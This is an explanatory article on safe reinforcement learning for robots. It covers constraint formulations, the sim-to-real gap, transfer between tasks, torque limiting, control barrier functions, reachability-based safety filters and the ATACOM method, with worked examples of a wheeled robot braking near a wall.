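# Safe Reinforcement Learning for Robots, within One Task and from One Task to the Next

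## How robots learn by trial and error, and why that can do harm

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a system learns how to act by trying actions and receiving a numerical score for the results. Roboticists use it when they can state the goal but cannot write down the movements that achieve it. Safe reinforcement learning adds limits on harm so that the robot learns its job without injuring people, breaking things or wrecking itself. This is difficult because the robot must sometimes act before it knows what the action will do. A related line of research, lifelong learning, concerns robots that learn one job after another. What a robot learned about danger in an earlier job may either prevent or cause accidents in a later one.

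Suppose a small wheeled robot is in a corridor that ends at a wall, and it has to reach a stopping point near the wall quickly without hitting the wall. On a dry floor, its brakes slow it by 2 metres per second every second (2 m/s²).

### States, actions and rewards

*Safe and Robust Reinforcement Learning* (Yamagata and Santos-Rodríguez, 2024) describes learning as a loop of time steps. At each step the robot observes its *state*, here its distance from the wall and its speed. It then chooses an *action*, which is to speed up, hold its speed or brake. The motors, brakes and floor determine the next state, according to a rule called the *dynamics*. The robot also receives a *reward*, here the number of metres it has just gained towards its stopping point. Its *policy*, written π, is the rule it uses to choose an action from what it observes. Often the policy gives each action a probability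 instead of fixing one. An *episode* is one run from the start of the corridor until the robot stops, crashes or runs out of time, after which someone puts it back at the start.

A single reward is a poor guide to whether an action was wise. Speeding up just before the wall earns extra metres now and a crash a moment later. Learning algorithms therefore often estimate a *value function*, V(s), which is the total reward that the robot can expect from state s onwards if it keeps to its policy:

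V(s) = E[ r(s₀, a₀) + γ r(s₁, a₁) + γ² r(s₂, a₂) + … ], with s₀ = s

Here r(s, a) is the reward for action a in state s, and E is the average over all random outcomes. The discount factor γ, a number below 1, makes later rewards count for a little less than earlier ones. A spot near the wall has a high value at walking pace and a low value at full speed.

At the start, the robot has neither a good value function nor a good policy, so it has to collect data through *exploration*, which means trying actions whose results are uncertain in order to learn from them. *Safe Learning in Robotics* (Brunke, Greeff and colleagues, 2021) describes a long-standing dilemma between acting on what the robot already knows and taking actions that look worse, and may be unsafe, to learn more. If the wheeled robot has always braked early, it has to brake later to find out whether that saves time, and it will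 collide with something if it brakes too late.

### Reward, cost and the safety budget

The simplest way to discourage collisions is to subtract points from the reward for each one. This fails when the penalty is too small relative to the reward for driving recklessly. For example, if a collision loses 5 points and reckless driving gains 6 over the same runs, the policy that crashes scores highest.

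The standard formal problem avoids this by keeping harm in a separate account. It builds on the Markov decision process, which has four parts in the notation of Coursey, Diaz-Gonzalez and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Continual Reinforcement Learning in Non-stationary Environments*: the set of states S, the set of actions A, the dynamics p(s′|s, a) and the reward r(s, a). The dynamics give the probability of reaching state s′ after action a in state s. ("Markov" means that this probability depends only on the present state and action, and not on how the robot got there.) A *constrained* Markov decision process, or CMDP, adds two things. One is a *cost* c(s, a), a number that the system records when something unsafe happens. The other is a *safety budget* d, the largest expected total cost that the builder will accept. The problem is then:

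choose π to maximise J(π) = E[ Σ γᵗ r(sₜ, aₜ) ]

subject to C(π) = E[ Σ γᵗ c(sₜ, aₜ) ] ≤ d

The goal is to find the policy that earns the most reward among all policies whose expected cost stays within the budget. Wendl, As and colleagues (2026) point out in *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* that separating cost from reward keeps a robot from scoring well through harmful behaviour, since no amount of reward can make up for exceeding the budget.

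For the wheeled robot, let the cost be 1 when it touches the wall and 0 otherwise, and let a collision end the episode. If we ignore the discount, C(π) is the probability of a collision in an episode, and a budget of 0.01 permits one collision per hundred episodes on average. Because the limit holds only on average, it is a soft limit and does not rule out a crash in the next run. The discount also gives later collisions less weight. With γ = 0.99, a collision a hundred steps ahead counts as only about 0.37 of a collision.

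### Safe at the end of training, unsafe on the way

The budget in the CMDP applies to the policy that solves the problem, but a learning robot drives with a whole series of policies, π₁, π₂, π₃ and so on, before it reaches that one. Keeping people and walls safe during learning requires the much stronger condition that C(πₙ) ≤ d for every episode n. Wendl and colleagues call this the crux of safe exploration. A collision cannot be undone, but the builder can accept that the robot performs badly for a while and loses some reward compared with the best permitted policy (its *regret*).

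Many well-known algorithms do not meet the stronger demand. *Safe Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (Wachi and colleagues, 2023) tested three of them in Safety Gym, a set of simulated navigation tasks. TRPO ignores safety by design, while TRPO-Lagrangian and CPO are designed to respect a safety limit. All three broke the limit repeatedly, especially early in training. *Safe Reinforcement Learning on the Constraint Manifold* (Liu, Bou-Ammar and colleagues, 2024) concludes from results like these that such methods are unsuitable for learning on a real robot.

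Lagrangian methods, the most common family of safe reinforcement learning algorithms according to *Directional Constraints for Efficient Exploration in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026), penalize unsafe behavior and increase the penalty when the measured amount exceeds a set limit. They therefore correct the robot's behavior only after accidents have happened. Learning to predict danger has a similar weakness. In *Handling Long-Term Safety and Uncertainty in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Günster, Liu and colleagues (2024) trained a function to predict future violations, and acknowledged that the robot had to visit unsafe states for the function to learn where they are, which is acceptable in a simulator but a serious obstacle on a physical robot.

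Exploring safely is a circular problem, as the problem statement of *DOPE* (2021), a safe exploration algorithm, makes explicit. The robot should use only safe policies, but which policies are safe depends on the dynamics, which the robot is exploring to learn. It therefore has to be given some prior knowledge, such as a rough model of itself or a cautious policy to start from. Brunke and colleagues make the strong claim that safety guarantees can come only from the assumptions and structure in how the engineer sets up the problem. Wendl and colleagues, for instance, prove that their robot stays within budget in every episode with high probability, but they assume that it begins with a safe policy.

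In *Safe Reinforcement Learning for Robotics*, a talk on the same research programme, Liu separates "safe exploration", which keeps the robot safe throughout training, from "safe policy learning", which produces a safe policy by the end of training. Safe exploration makes learning on a real robot possible, but it needs extensive knowledge of the robot and its limits, and it scales badly to complex systems. Safe policy learning needs less of this knowledge and adapts to more tasks. The term "safe reinforcement learning" covers both; the definition that Yamagata and Santos-Rodríguez adopt includes constraints "during the learning and/or deployment processes". Anyone deciding whether a robot may learn on the job therefore needs to know which one a supplier means.

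### Why practice in simulation does not remove the problem

A robot can first learn by trial and error in simulation, where it can hit a wall ten thousand times without hurting anyone. In *The Reality Gap in Robotics*, Aljalbout, Xing and colleagues (2025) credit simulation for four-legged robots that walk steadily over rough ground and drones that outperformed human racing champions. Simulation is a sensible place to start, but much of the risk remains when the robot leaves it.

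No simulator matches the world exactly, and the difference is called the *reality gap*. Several of the causes that Aljalbout and colleagues list directly affect wheeled robots. Friction varies from one patch of floor to the next, and debris makes it even less predictable. A battery under load delivers less voltage, so the motors produce less torque than the simulator predicts. Parts wear, commands arrive late, and people behave in ways that no model captures well. Protective measures can also widen the gap. Engineers often give a real robot virtual walls (barriers in software) that the simulator lacks, so the policy first encounters them on the hardware.

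Training can make a simulator's errors more harmful, because a policy may earn its high score by exploiting them. If every simulated floor lets a robot brake at 2 m/s², for example, the fastest policy for driving up to a wall brakes at the last possible moment. On a dusty patch of real floor, the robot can't brake that hard, so it hits the wall.

The usual remedy is *domain randomization*, training in many simulated worlds with different settings for properties such as friction and mass. The resulting policies often work on real machines, but they may not stay within a safety budget. *SPiDR* (As, Qu and colleagues, 2025) tested the method on a remote-controlled race car and on the Unitree Go1, a four-legged robot. The policies stayed within the budget in simulation but far exceeded it on both machines. This is partly because the budget applies to the average cost across the simulated worlds.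 Suppose that the wheeled robot trains on ten simulated floors, never crashes on nine of them, and crashes in one episode out of ten on the last. Its average cost is 0.01, exactly on budget. If the real floor resembles the last one, the robot's true cost is 0.1, ten times the budget.

As and colleagues then changed the training so that several simulators with different settings predict the next state at each step, and the algorithm adds a penalty to the cost where the predictions disagree. The robot learns to avoid situations that the simulators model poorly. Policies from this method stayed within the limit on both machines, with no noticeable loss of walking performance on the Go1. This is good evidence that safe behavior learned in careful simulation can transfer to real robots, but five real trials for the car and ten for the Go1 are far too few to establish a low accident rate. The method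 also cannot detect a mistake that all the simulators share. For example, if every simulated floor is dry, the simulators will agree on wrong predictions for a wet one.

Engineers cannot simulate a condition that did not occur to them, whether they are building a planetary rover or an ordinary robot. In 2009 NASA's Mars rover Spirit became stuck in soft soil, and its operators never found a manoeuvre to free it. *Lifelong Reinforcement Learning On Mobile Robots* (Isele, 2018) suggests that a rover able to learn how its movements affected different soils might have avoided the trap or got out of it, though this is speculation.

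A policy trained in simulation can't improve on the real robot unless it keeps learning there. Liu and colleagues trained a robot arm to play air hockey, and it succeeded in 87% of attempts in simulation but only 12% on the real table. It still struck the puck hard, but small errors in direction ruined the shots. According to Liu's talk, another 3,000 episodes of training on the real table, which took about 24 hours, raised the success rate to 71%. Training from scratch would have taken more than 100 hours. The arm could explore on the real table because the method allowed only actions that were safe according to a known model of the arm.

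The value function learned in simulation fitted the real table so badly that further training would at first have made the policy rapidly worse. The researchers therefore had to hold the policy fixed until they had collected 100 episodes and corrected the value function. This matters for safety because a robot that behaves well on delivery may behave worse soon after it starts to learn on site.

### From one task to the next

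A *task* is one goal together with one set of dynamics. A new goal makes a new task, and so does a new floor, a heavier load or a damaged limb. In one of the simulated tests that Coursey and colleagues built, a running robot loses a leg and later gets it back, and each change starts a new task even though the goal stays the same.

The wheeled robot's first task is the straight corridor with the dry floor. Later tasks have new routes, with walls in other places, and a slippery floor on which the brakes slow the robot by less than 2 m/s². On a new route, the robot can still use what it learned about braking, but its knowledge of the corridor is useless. The slippery floor makes its knowledge of braking useless and leaves its knowledge of the corridor intact.

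*Transfer* is the use of what a robot learned in one task to learn another. *Lifelong learning*, also called continual learning, means learning a sequence of tasks while keeping and reusing what came before. Its characteristic failure is *forgetting*, a loss of performance or safety on an earlier task that results from learning a later one. Neural networks are prone to it because the same parameters serve every task, and training on the new task changes them. Coursey and colleagues turn the absence of forgetting into a condition. For every earlier task k and every state s, the present policy π must satisfy

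Vₖ(s; π) ≥ Vₖ(s; πₖ) − ε

where Vₖ is the value function in task k, πₖ is the best policy for that task, and ε is the loss that the builder will tolerate. Their safe version adds that the policy must also keep within the budget of every earlier task as well as the present one. They assume that the robot knows when the task changes. A robot that rolls onto a wet patch gets no such notice.

The argument for combining transfer with safety is that earlier experience can replace dangerous trials. A robot that already brakes well does not have to learn braking again by hitting walls. Isele argues that a good starting policy makes a robot safer and more predictable from its first attempt at a new task, and that needing fewer trials also reduces wear and the risk of damage.

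But the earlier experience may be wrong for the new task. Isele notes that tasks can be related, unrelated or in conflict, and that sharing knowledge between conflicting tasks makes learning worse, an effect called *negative transfer*. It can also make a wheeled robot crash. If the robot brakes at the point that was correct on the dry floor, it will hit the wall on the slippery one, and nothing in its past experience would lead it to brake earlier.

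Fewer trials also do not always mean less danger, because safety depends more on which trials transfer removes than on how many. Isele applied an existing transfer method, PG-ELLA, to mobile robots and found that it reduced the number of trials they needed. But the method learns a rough policy for each new task from a random start before refining it with knowledge from other tasks. The remaining trials were therefore mostly the unpredictable early ones, when a robot is most likely to damage itself or hurt someone.

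The builder first sets the limits, then chooses how to constrain exploration, whether by correcting actions, switching to a recovery policy or gradually widening a safe policy. If the robot will face more than one task, the builder also has to choose what to carry over and protect it as the tasks accumulate. The builder judges the guarantee last, because what it covers depends on all the earlier choices.

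## Setting the safety limits before learning starts

Before the robot moves, its builder has to decide which events count as unsafe, how to quantify them and how much of them to accept. They must also decide whether the limit applies during training or only to the finished policy. These decisions come before the choice of algorithm, because most algorithms handle only one form of limit. *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wachi, Shen and Sui, 2024) describes seven common forms. Three of them, plus one from finance, cover most of what a robot builder needs.

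### Four forms of limit

A limit on *expected total cost* is the one in the CMDP:

E[ Σ γᵗ c(sₜ, aₜ) ] ≤ d

Limiting the average cost per episode is attractive mainly for practical reasons. Cost adds up over an episode just as reward does, so an algorithm can estimate both with the same kind of value function. Most well-known algorithms use this kind of limit, and they are available as free software. The drawback is that an average doesn't show how the cost is spread over episodes.

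A limit on the *probability of failure per episode* is closer to what people mean when they ask how often a robot crashes:

P( the robot is in an unsafe state at any step of the episode ) ≤ δ

Touching the wall for one step and scraping along it for forty both count as one failure. But each episode then gives the learning algorithm only a single yes or no. Mestres, Gabbita and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning*, trained a humanoid robot and a small drone, and found that this form tended to stall learning, possibly because the signal was so sparse. They used a limit on total cost instead, relying on a simple inequality:

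P( any unsafe step ) ≤ E[ number of unsafe steps ]

This holds because every failed episode contains at least one unsafe step. If the average count is at most 0.05, the robot fails in at most 5% of episodes. But the substitute can be much stricter than necessary. A robot that scrapes the wall for 40 steps in one episode out of 100 has a failure probability of 0.01, but its average count is 0.4, eight times the budget.

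A limit *at every time step* does not allow the robot to make up for a bad moment with good ones:

c(sₜ, aₜ) ≤ ξ for every step t

In this form, the safety limit is a hard limit. According to Wachi and colleagues, hard limits are easier to handle than cumulative ones, both in theory and in practice, and algorithms that guarantee safety during training typically use them. The threshold ξ can also change along the way, as a speed limit does on a road. Hard limits usually reduce the reward.

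Brunke and colleagues describe a softer version, in which the limit holds at each step with a stated probability. Even a small chance of violation per step adds up over an episode. If the wheeled robot takes 200 steps per episode and each has an independent 0.1% chance of a violation, about 18% of episodes will contain at least one. Reducing that to 5% requires a chance of about 0.025% per step.

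The form borrowed from finance limits the worst outcomes. *Conditional value at risk*, or CVaR, is the average cost of the worst episodes. He, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Safety-Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Post-Training Reachability Verification for Robot Navigation*, define it as follows, where C is the total cost of one episode:

CVaR_α(C) = min over u of { u + E[ max(C − u, 0) ] / (1 − α) } ≤ b

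With α = 0.95, this is the average cost of the worst 5% of episodes, and the u that gives the minimum is the cost at which those episodes begin. Suppose that the wheeled robot incurs a cost of 1 for each step that it spends within 10 centimetres of the wall, and compare two ways of driving:

| Behavior over 100 episodes | Expected total cost | Probability of an unsafe step in an episode | CVaR (worst 5%) |
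|---|---|---|---|
| 2 unsafe steps in every episode | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| 40 unsafe steps in 5 episodes, none in the other 95 | 2 | 0.05 | 40 |

Suppose two policies have the same expected cost, but the first often brings the robot near a wall briefly, while the second does so rarely but for longer. A limit on expected cost treats the two as equal. A limit on failure probability favors the second, and a limit on conditional value at risk (CVaR), the average cost of the worst outcomes, favors the first. If a brief approach to the wall is harmless and a long one is not, CVaR is the better choice.

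A builder could go further and limit the single worst outcome, but *RACER* (Stachowicz and Levine, 2024) points out that this figure is very noisy and may have no upper bound in a system with randomness. CVaR is less pessimistic, but it adds little when an episode counts as 1 if it ends in a collision and 0 otherwise. CVaR is then the collision probability divided by 0.05, up to a maximum of 1, so limiting it to 0.5 is the same as limiting the collision probability to 0.025.

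He and colleagues trained a simulated wheeled robot under a CVaR limit. It reached its goal in 98.3% of runs and collided in 1.7%. Among methods that limit average cost, the best reached the goal in 90% of runs and collided in 4%. But an older CVaR method, CVaR-CPO, collided in 24% of runs on the same tasks, so the choice of algorithm matters at least as much as the form of the limit.

### What a budget of 0.05 permits

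If a collision costs 1 and ends the episode, and nothing else has a cost, an undiscounted budget of 0.05 permits a collision in one episode out of 20. Over 500 training episodes, a robot that uses the whole budget will have

500 × 0.05 = 25 collisions on average

The number of collisions would vary by chance between about 15 and 35 from one training run to another. The probability of no collisions is less than one in a hundred billion. If the algorithm respects the budget only at the end of training, the expected number of collisions is higher than 25.

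The collision probability per episode would have to be about 1 in 10,000 for the robot to have a 95% chance of completing all 500 episodes without a collision. A hard limit is stricter because it permits no collisions at all, even in the first episode, when the robot has learned nothing.

To meet a hard limit, the robot has to look ahead. *Handling Long-Term Safety and Uncertainty in Safe Reinforcement Learning* separates a *safe* state, which breaks no limit now, from a *feasible* one, from which the robot's policy will never break a limit later. At 2 m/s, half a metre from the wall, the wheeled robot is safe but not feasible, since its brakes need a full metre to stop it. If v is its speed, x its distance from the wall and a its braking deceleration, it must satisfy

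v² ≤ 2ax

at every step of all 500 episodes, with some margin for delays. The builder therefore needs a value for a that holds on the worst patch of floor. If the brakes manage only 1 m/s² there, the stopping distance from 2 m/s doubles to 2 metres. Where nobody can put a bound on the worst case, a hard limit is a wish, and the builder has to settle for a probability.

### Which failures to count

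Whether 25 collisions are acceptable depends on their consequences. Some projects count only the failures that a person has to put right. *Failure-Aware RL* (Li, Lei and colleagues, 2026) calls these *intervention-requiring failures* and gives examples such as a robot spilling water, breaking a glass or knocking an object out of its own reach. The cost is 1 for such a failure and 0 for everything else.

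There are good reasons to count this way. A robot that nudges a box off course can push it back and learn from the mistake, but a broken glass stops training until someone clears it up. Stachowicz and Levine had a similar reason when they trained a tenth-scale car to drive fast off-road, because a person may have to reset the car after a crash or rollover, which takes time and effort. These failures are also easy to recognize, so people are unlikely to disagree about the count.

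However, the count is a poor measure of danger. In one of the tests by Li and colleagues, a ball that rolls out of bounds counts as a failure, and so does an object that would have broken when it hit a wall. A mobile robot that bumps someone's ankle and drives on needs no help, so the bump would not count. A robot that works near people needs a separate limit for contact with them.

### Limits written by hand and limits learned from failures

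The robot's software also has to recognize when the robot is breaking a limit. Yamagata and Santos-Rodríguez distinguish explicit limits, which are formulas that a computer can check, from implicit ones, which are too complex to write down, so the system has to learn them.

People can write a limit by hand when the danger depends on something the robot can measure, such as joint torque (the twisting force of a motor), speed or distance. For their walking humanoid, Mestres and colleagues required the base of the body to stay at least 0.67 metres above the floor and to tilt no more than about 20 degrees sideways and 29 degrees forwards or backwards. For their wheeled robot, He and colleagues used two distances. Each step spent within the larger distance of an obstacle incurs a cost of 1, which gives the robot a warning before it hits anything. Coming within the smaller distance counts as a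 collision and ends the episode.

A formula can be easy to check and still be wrong. *Handling Long-Term Safety* compared two hand-written limits for a simulated arm playing air hockey, only one of which ensured that the arm could stay within its limits later on. With the other, the arm broke the limits about as much as it did under an algorithm that ignores safety.

Learning the limit makes sense when no one can write a formula for it. In one task, Li and colleagues had a real robot arm kick a ball across uneven turf, where it is hard to say in advance which kicks will send the ball out of bounds. An operator steered the arm into typical failures by remote control, and a model learned from the recordings to predict failures a few steps ahead. Recording these failures, the task itself and recoveries took 30 to 60 minutes of human work per task. Over three tasks, with 50 training episodes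 each, the arm had 73.1% fewer failures that required intervention than under the same kind of training without protection. Part of this reduction came from a separate recovery policy that took over when the model predicted a failure.

The approach depends on being able to stage failures that do little damage. In the arm's wall-avoidance task, the researchers only assumed that the object was fragile, so they could hit the wall with it repeatedly. No one can stage injuries to people in the same way. To prevent those, the builder needs either a hand-written limit or failures recorded in simulation, which carry the simulator's errors. Hand-written and learned limits can also be combined. The wheeled robot could have a fixed top speed and learn for itself which corners are slippery.

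### Reducing harm by limiting torque

All the limits so far make failures rarer, but a builder can also make each failure less harmful, for example by limiting speed. If the wheeled robot weighs 10 kilograms, it hits the wall with 20 joules of energy at 2 m/s but only 1.25 joules at 0.5 m/s. Slower driving also shortens the stopping distance, but it makes the impact less harmful even if the robot's policy is useless.

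Held, McCarthy and colleagues (2017), in *Probabilistically Safe Policy Transfer*, built a training method on this idea. They wanted to move a policy from simulation to a real robot arm, where it might at first behave badly. They defined safety as a limit on expected damage, and assumed that damage can happen only while the robot is breaking some stated rule. Expected damage is then at most the rate at which the robot breaks the rule, pᵤ, multiplied by the most damage it can do when that happens. They also assumed that this maximum rises in proportion to the torque limit T, which gives

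pᵤ × T ≤ D_safe

where D_safe is the damage that the builder will accept. A clumsy robot may move weakly, and a strong one must rarely break the rule.

Training starts with a torque limit below D_safe, so the condition holds even if the robot breaks the rule all the time. After each batch of episodes, the algorithm measures pᵤ and updates the policy. It then estimates how much worse pᵤ could get in the next batch, for two reasons:

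- A new torque limit may allow stronger movements than before. The algorithm adds the probability that the policy would have chosen a torque at or beyond the old limit, as if all such movements were unsafe.
- The updated policy may choose different actions. The algorithm adds the share of its action probabilities that could have changed, again as if every change were unsafe.

The new torque limit is D_safe divided by this pessimistic estimate. For example, suppose D_safe is 0.5 and the robot breaks the rule 20% of the time. With Held and colleagues' settings, the allowance for the policy update is about 0.13. If the allowance for stronger movements is 0.05, the estimate is 0.20 + 0.13 + 0.05 = 0.38, and the torque limit becomes 0.5 / 0.38 ≈ 1.3 newton metres (N·m). If the robot then breaks the rule more often, the limit falls again. The limit can rise by at most 5% per batch.

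They tested the method on a PR2, a two-armed research robot, which had to swirl a cup without tilting it too far. In simulation, they made the arm much lighter than the one on which the policy had trained. With a fixed limit of 3 N·m, expected damage was high, especially early on. With the adjustable limit, which started at 0.1 N·m, expected damage stayed below D_safe. When the researchers removed either of the two allowances, the robot exceeded D_safe. It also exceeded D_safe in some trials of the full method, which they attributed to small batches.

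On the real PR2, expected damage stayed within the limit in all three runs. In a later test with almonds in the cup, the robot spilled an average of 7.8 almonds in about eight minutes of swirling with the method and 18.2 without torque limits, over five repeats. This is a clear improvement on one task, but the guarantee is weaker than the formula suggests. Friction in the real arm was so high that training had to start at 1.8 N·m, above the D_safe of 1.3, so the condition would have failed at the start if the robot had broken the rule more than 72% of the time. Nobody measured how damage depends on torque, so D_safe is in units of torque, and a builder cannot use it to predict how many almonds will fall. Low torque can even cause harm, for example when an arm is too weak to hold its load.

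Stachowicz and Levine later applied a similar idea to their car. The car was limited to cautious actions at first, and the limits widened only when the learned predictions showed little risk near them. During training, it had fewer than half as many failures as with an earlier method, and almost none at high speed. It also ended up more than 10% faster.

### Signs of a badly chosen limit

If a robot stands still, it may be unable to do the task within its safety limit. In *Handling Long-Term Safety*, a simulated cart had to carry an upright pole along a rail. With a cost budget of 0.1 or 5, the cart stayed at its starting point and balanced the pole there. The algorithm tightens its safety threshold whenever cost exceeds the budget, and the threshold shrank towards zero because the cart could not find a way to travel within the budget. The main results use a budget of 40. A second algorithm,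 which only penalizes violations more heavily, lost less performance under the tight budgets because it did not enforce them strictly. If the machine is dangerous, standing still is better than exceeding the budget, and the builder should look for a slower way to do the task, or better brakes, before raising the budget.

The opposite problem is a robot that uses its whole safety budget. An algorithm that can earn more reward by taking more risk will do so up to the limit, though builders tend to expect the robot to reach it only rarely. Some algorithms do this by design. Held and colleagues set the torque limit at the highest value that their damage estimate permits, and the cart's algorithm loosens its threshold when cost falls below the budget. If the wheeled robot's collision rate climbs to 0.05 and stays there, the algorithm is working correctly, so a builder who would be alarmed by 25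 collisions should choose a lower limit before learning starts.

Harm that the cost function leaves out is harder to notice because the recorded costs stay low. If only hitting the wall has a cost, the wheeled robot can drive over cables and people's feet without recording any. Someone has to watch the runs to look for harm that the cost function misses.

Near misses can also go unrecorded. He and colleagues calculated every action that a trained policy might choose if its sensor readings were slightly wrong, and checked whether all of them stayed within the safety margins. The policy with the lowest average cost passed in 97.4% of the tested states, while their own policy, with a higher average cost, passed in 99.1%. This check can also miss unsafe policies. One trained with no cost limit passed in 98.4% of states but collided in 15% of its runs.

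## Correcting dangerous actions with a known model of the robot

A hard limit needs something to enforce it at every step. If the builder has a usable model of the robot, a *safety filter* can do this by checking each action that the policy proposes and replacing it if it would lead to danger. The learning algorithm can stay the same, and the protection starts in the first episode, when the policy is at its worst. Each control step goes as follows:

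1. The policy proposes an action.
2. The filter uses the model to predict the next state, and checks whether the robot could still avoid breaking a limit from there.
3. If it could, the robot carries out the proposed action. If not, the filter finds the safe action nearest to the proposed one, and the robot carries out that action instead.

### A braking decision

The wheeled robot is on the dry floor, 0.7 m from the wall, and moving towards it at 1.5 m/s. Its brakes slow it by 2 m/s², and it chooses a new acceleration every 0.1 s. To stop, it needs

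1.5² / (2 × 2) = 0.5625 m

so the state is safe, with about 14 cm to spare. The policy now requests an acceleration of +1 m/s². Over the next 0.1 s the robot would travel 0.155 m and reach 1.6 m/s. That would leave 0.545 m, but the robot would need 1.6² / 4 = 0.64 m to stop. Even under full braking it would hit the wall at about 0.6 m/s.

The filter therefore looks for the acceleration u closest to +1 that leaves enough room:

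0.7 − 0.15 − 0.005u ≥ (1.5 + 0.1u)² / 4

The left side is the distance remaining after the step, and the right side is the stopping distance at the new speed. The largest u that satisfies this is about −0.16 m/s², so the robot slows down slightly instead of speeding up.

A filter that checked only the next position would have allowed the original request, because the robot would still have been half a metre from the wall.

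### Control barrier functions

The correction to −0.16 m/s² uses up the whole margin. At the next step, the only safe action is full braking, so the robot goes from coasting to an emergency stop within a tenth of a second. A *control barrier function* makes the filter brake earlier and more gently.

The builder chooses a function h(s) that is positive in safe states and zero at the edge of safety. For the wheeled robot, a good choice is the distance that would remain after an emergency stop, h = x − v²/(2a), where x is the distance to the wall, v the speed and a the braking deceleration. Here h is 0.1375 m. In the definition that Yang, Werner and colleagues (2025), in *CBF-RL*, use, h is a control barrier function if every state offers some action that keeps h from falling too fast. In its simplest form, the condition is

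ḣ(s, u) ≥ −λ h(s)

where ḣ is the rate at which h changes under action u, and λ is a positive number that the builder picks. Far from the wall, h may fall quickly. At the edge, where h = 0, it may not fall at all. The filter then solves a small optimisation problem at every step:

minimise (u − u_requested)² subject to ḣ(s, u) ≥ −λ h(s)

This is a *quadratic program*, a type of problem that computers solve quickly. For the wheeled robot, ḣ = −v − vu/a, so the condition becomes

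u ≤ a(λh/v − 1)

With λ = 5 per second, the largest permitted acceleration is 2 × (5 × 0.1375/1.5 − 1) ≈ −1.08 m/s², so the robot must brake firmly. With λ = 10 it is about −0.17 m/s², almost the same as in the first calculation. Increasing λ lets the robot drive fast for longer before it brakes.

With a single limit, the corrected action is given by a formula like the one above. A robot with many limits normally has to run a numerical solver at every step, which is difficult at very high control rates. *Explicit Control Barrier Function-based Safety Filters and their Resource-Aware Computation* (Mestres, Mousavi and colleagues, 2025) derives a direct formula that avoids the solver.

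The condition on ḣ also assumes that the robot can adjust its action continuously, whereas a real controller holds each action for a whole time step. Yang and colleagues prove that the resulting error shrinks as the steps get shorter, and consider steps of up to about 0.01 s short enough. The wheeled robot's steps are ten times longer, so its filter should check the predicted next state directly:

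h(next state) ≥ ρ h(present state), with ρ between 0 and 1

Setting ρ = 0 gives the −0.16 m/s² of the first calculation, and ρ = 0.5 gives about −1.05 m/s².

To use this method, the builder needs a model of how each action changes h, and an h that the robot's motors and brakes can keep positive. The wheeled robot's h can be kept positive because full braking always holds it constant. *Refining Almost-Safe Value Functions on the Fly* (Tonkens, Kojima and colleagues, 2026) calls finding such a function for a machine with many joints a significant challenge, whether people design the function or a program learns it.

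### Hamilton-Jacobi reachability

*Hamilton-Jacobi reachability* calculates the edge of safety instead of leaving the builder to guess it. Let g(s) be the present safety margin, such as the distance to the wall, and let d be any disturbance that the builder considers possible, such as a push or a gust of wind. The calculation finds the function V that satisfies

V(s) = min{ g(s), max over u of min over d of V(next state) }

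V(s) is the smallest margin the robot will have from state s onwards if it acts as well as possible and the disturbances are as bad as possible. States with V(s) ≥ 0 form the largest set in which the robot can stay safe forever. The calculation also gives the best escape action in each state, which the filter can use when it rejects a proposal. For the wheeled robot without disturbances, V is x − v²/(2a), the same function used as h.

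The standard method divides the state space into a grid and calculates V in each cell, so computing time grows rapidly with the number of dimensions. With 100 values per dimension, the wheeled robot's distance and speed need 10,000 cells, while a six-dimensional state needs a trillion. Oh, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering*, put the practical limit at about six dimensions. For robots whose states have more dimensions, researchers train neural networks to approximate V, but this gives up the exact guarantee. Tonkens and colleagues instead start from a rough barrier function, which may even be unsafe, and use reachability calculations to repair it while the robot operates.

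Reachability needs a full model of the dynamics and a bound on the disturbances. Because the calculation is slow, engineers often do it in advance and assume that the model is perfect. *A Framework for Online Updates to Safe Sets for Uncertain Dynamics* (2020) warns that the resulting safe set can be wrong on the real robot, and proposes starting with a conservative set and updating it as the robot gathers data. The survey *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability in Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes a method by Hsu and colleagues that trains the backup controller against an opponent that picks the worst disturbance at each step. Before the robot takes a proposed action, the method checks that the backup controller could then keep the robot safe for a fixed number of steps under any disturbance within the bounds.

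In *Safe Learning in the Real World via Adaptive Shielding with Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability*, Lu, Gosain and colleagues (2025) used a filter of this kind while a real Turtlebot 2 learned. The Turtlebot 2 is a small wheeled research robot much like the one in the worked example. The filter starts from an approximate model, estimates the model's error in each region, and becomes more cautious where that error matters for safety. They describe the result as safe learning "with minimal human intervention". This is encouraging because the robot learned in the real world, but it is a weaker claim than a measured collision rate.

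### Learning on the constraint manifold

A filter lets the policy propose any action, then corrects the unsafe ones. ATACOM, which Liu and colleagues used to train the air hockey robot, instead redefines the policy's actions so that none of them is unsafe.

The builder writes each limit as k(s) ≤ 0 and adds a *slack variable* μ, which measures the remaining room, so that k(s) + μ = 0. The states and slack values that satisfy this equation form a surface called the *constraint manifold*. As long as the robot moves along the surface and μ stays positive, it cannot break the limit. The policy therefore chooses only a direction and speed along the surface, and ATACOM converts this choice into a motor command:

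command = −J⁺ψ − κJ⁺c + Bu

The first term cancels ψ, the drift towards the limit that would occur without action. If the robot has left the surface by an amount c = k(s) + μ, the second term pulls it back at a rate set by the positive constant κ. The third applies the policy's choice u along the directions B, which leave c unchanged. J contains the rates at which commands change c, and its pseudo-inverse J⁺ turns a desired change in c into a command. The command also includes a rate of change for the slack μ. ATACOM multiplies this rate by a factor that shrinks with μ, so the slack never reaches zero.

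The effect is easiest to see in a robot that obeys speed commands instantly. If μ is its distance from the wall in metres and the slack factor is 2μ, the speed towards the wall is

speed = u × 2μ / √(1 + 4μ²)

If the policy keeps outputting 1 m/s, the robot slows from 0.81 m/s at 0.7 m from the wall to 0.20 m/s at 10 cm and 0.02 m/s at 1 cm, and it never reaches the wall.

ATACOM needs a model that is linear in the action, and limits that are smooth functions. The motors must be able to deliver the command, and the robot must not be at more limits at once than it has independent controls. ATACOM does not need an initial safe policy, a backup policy or a solver.

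When Liu and colleagues evaluated the arm on the real air hockey table, its largest violation was close to zero. On a simulated drone, ATACOM had more safe episodes during training than a barrier filter, both with and without disturbances. They attribute this to ATACOM adjusting the action gradually as the drone approaches the limit. ATACOM was also faster to compute, but this saved only seven minutes in a five-hour training run.

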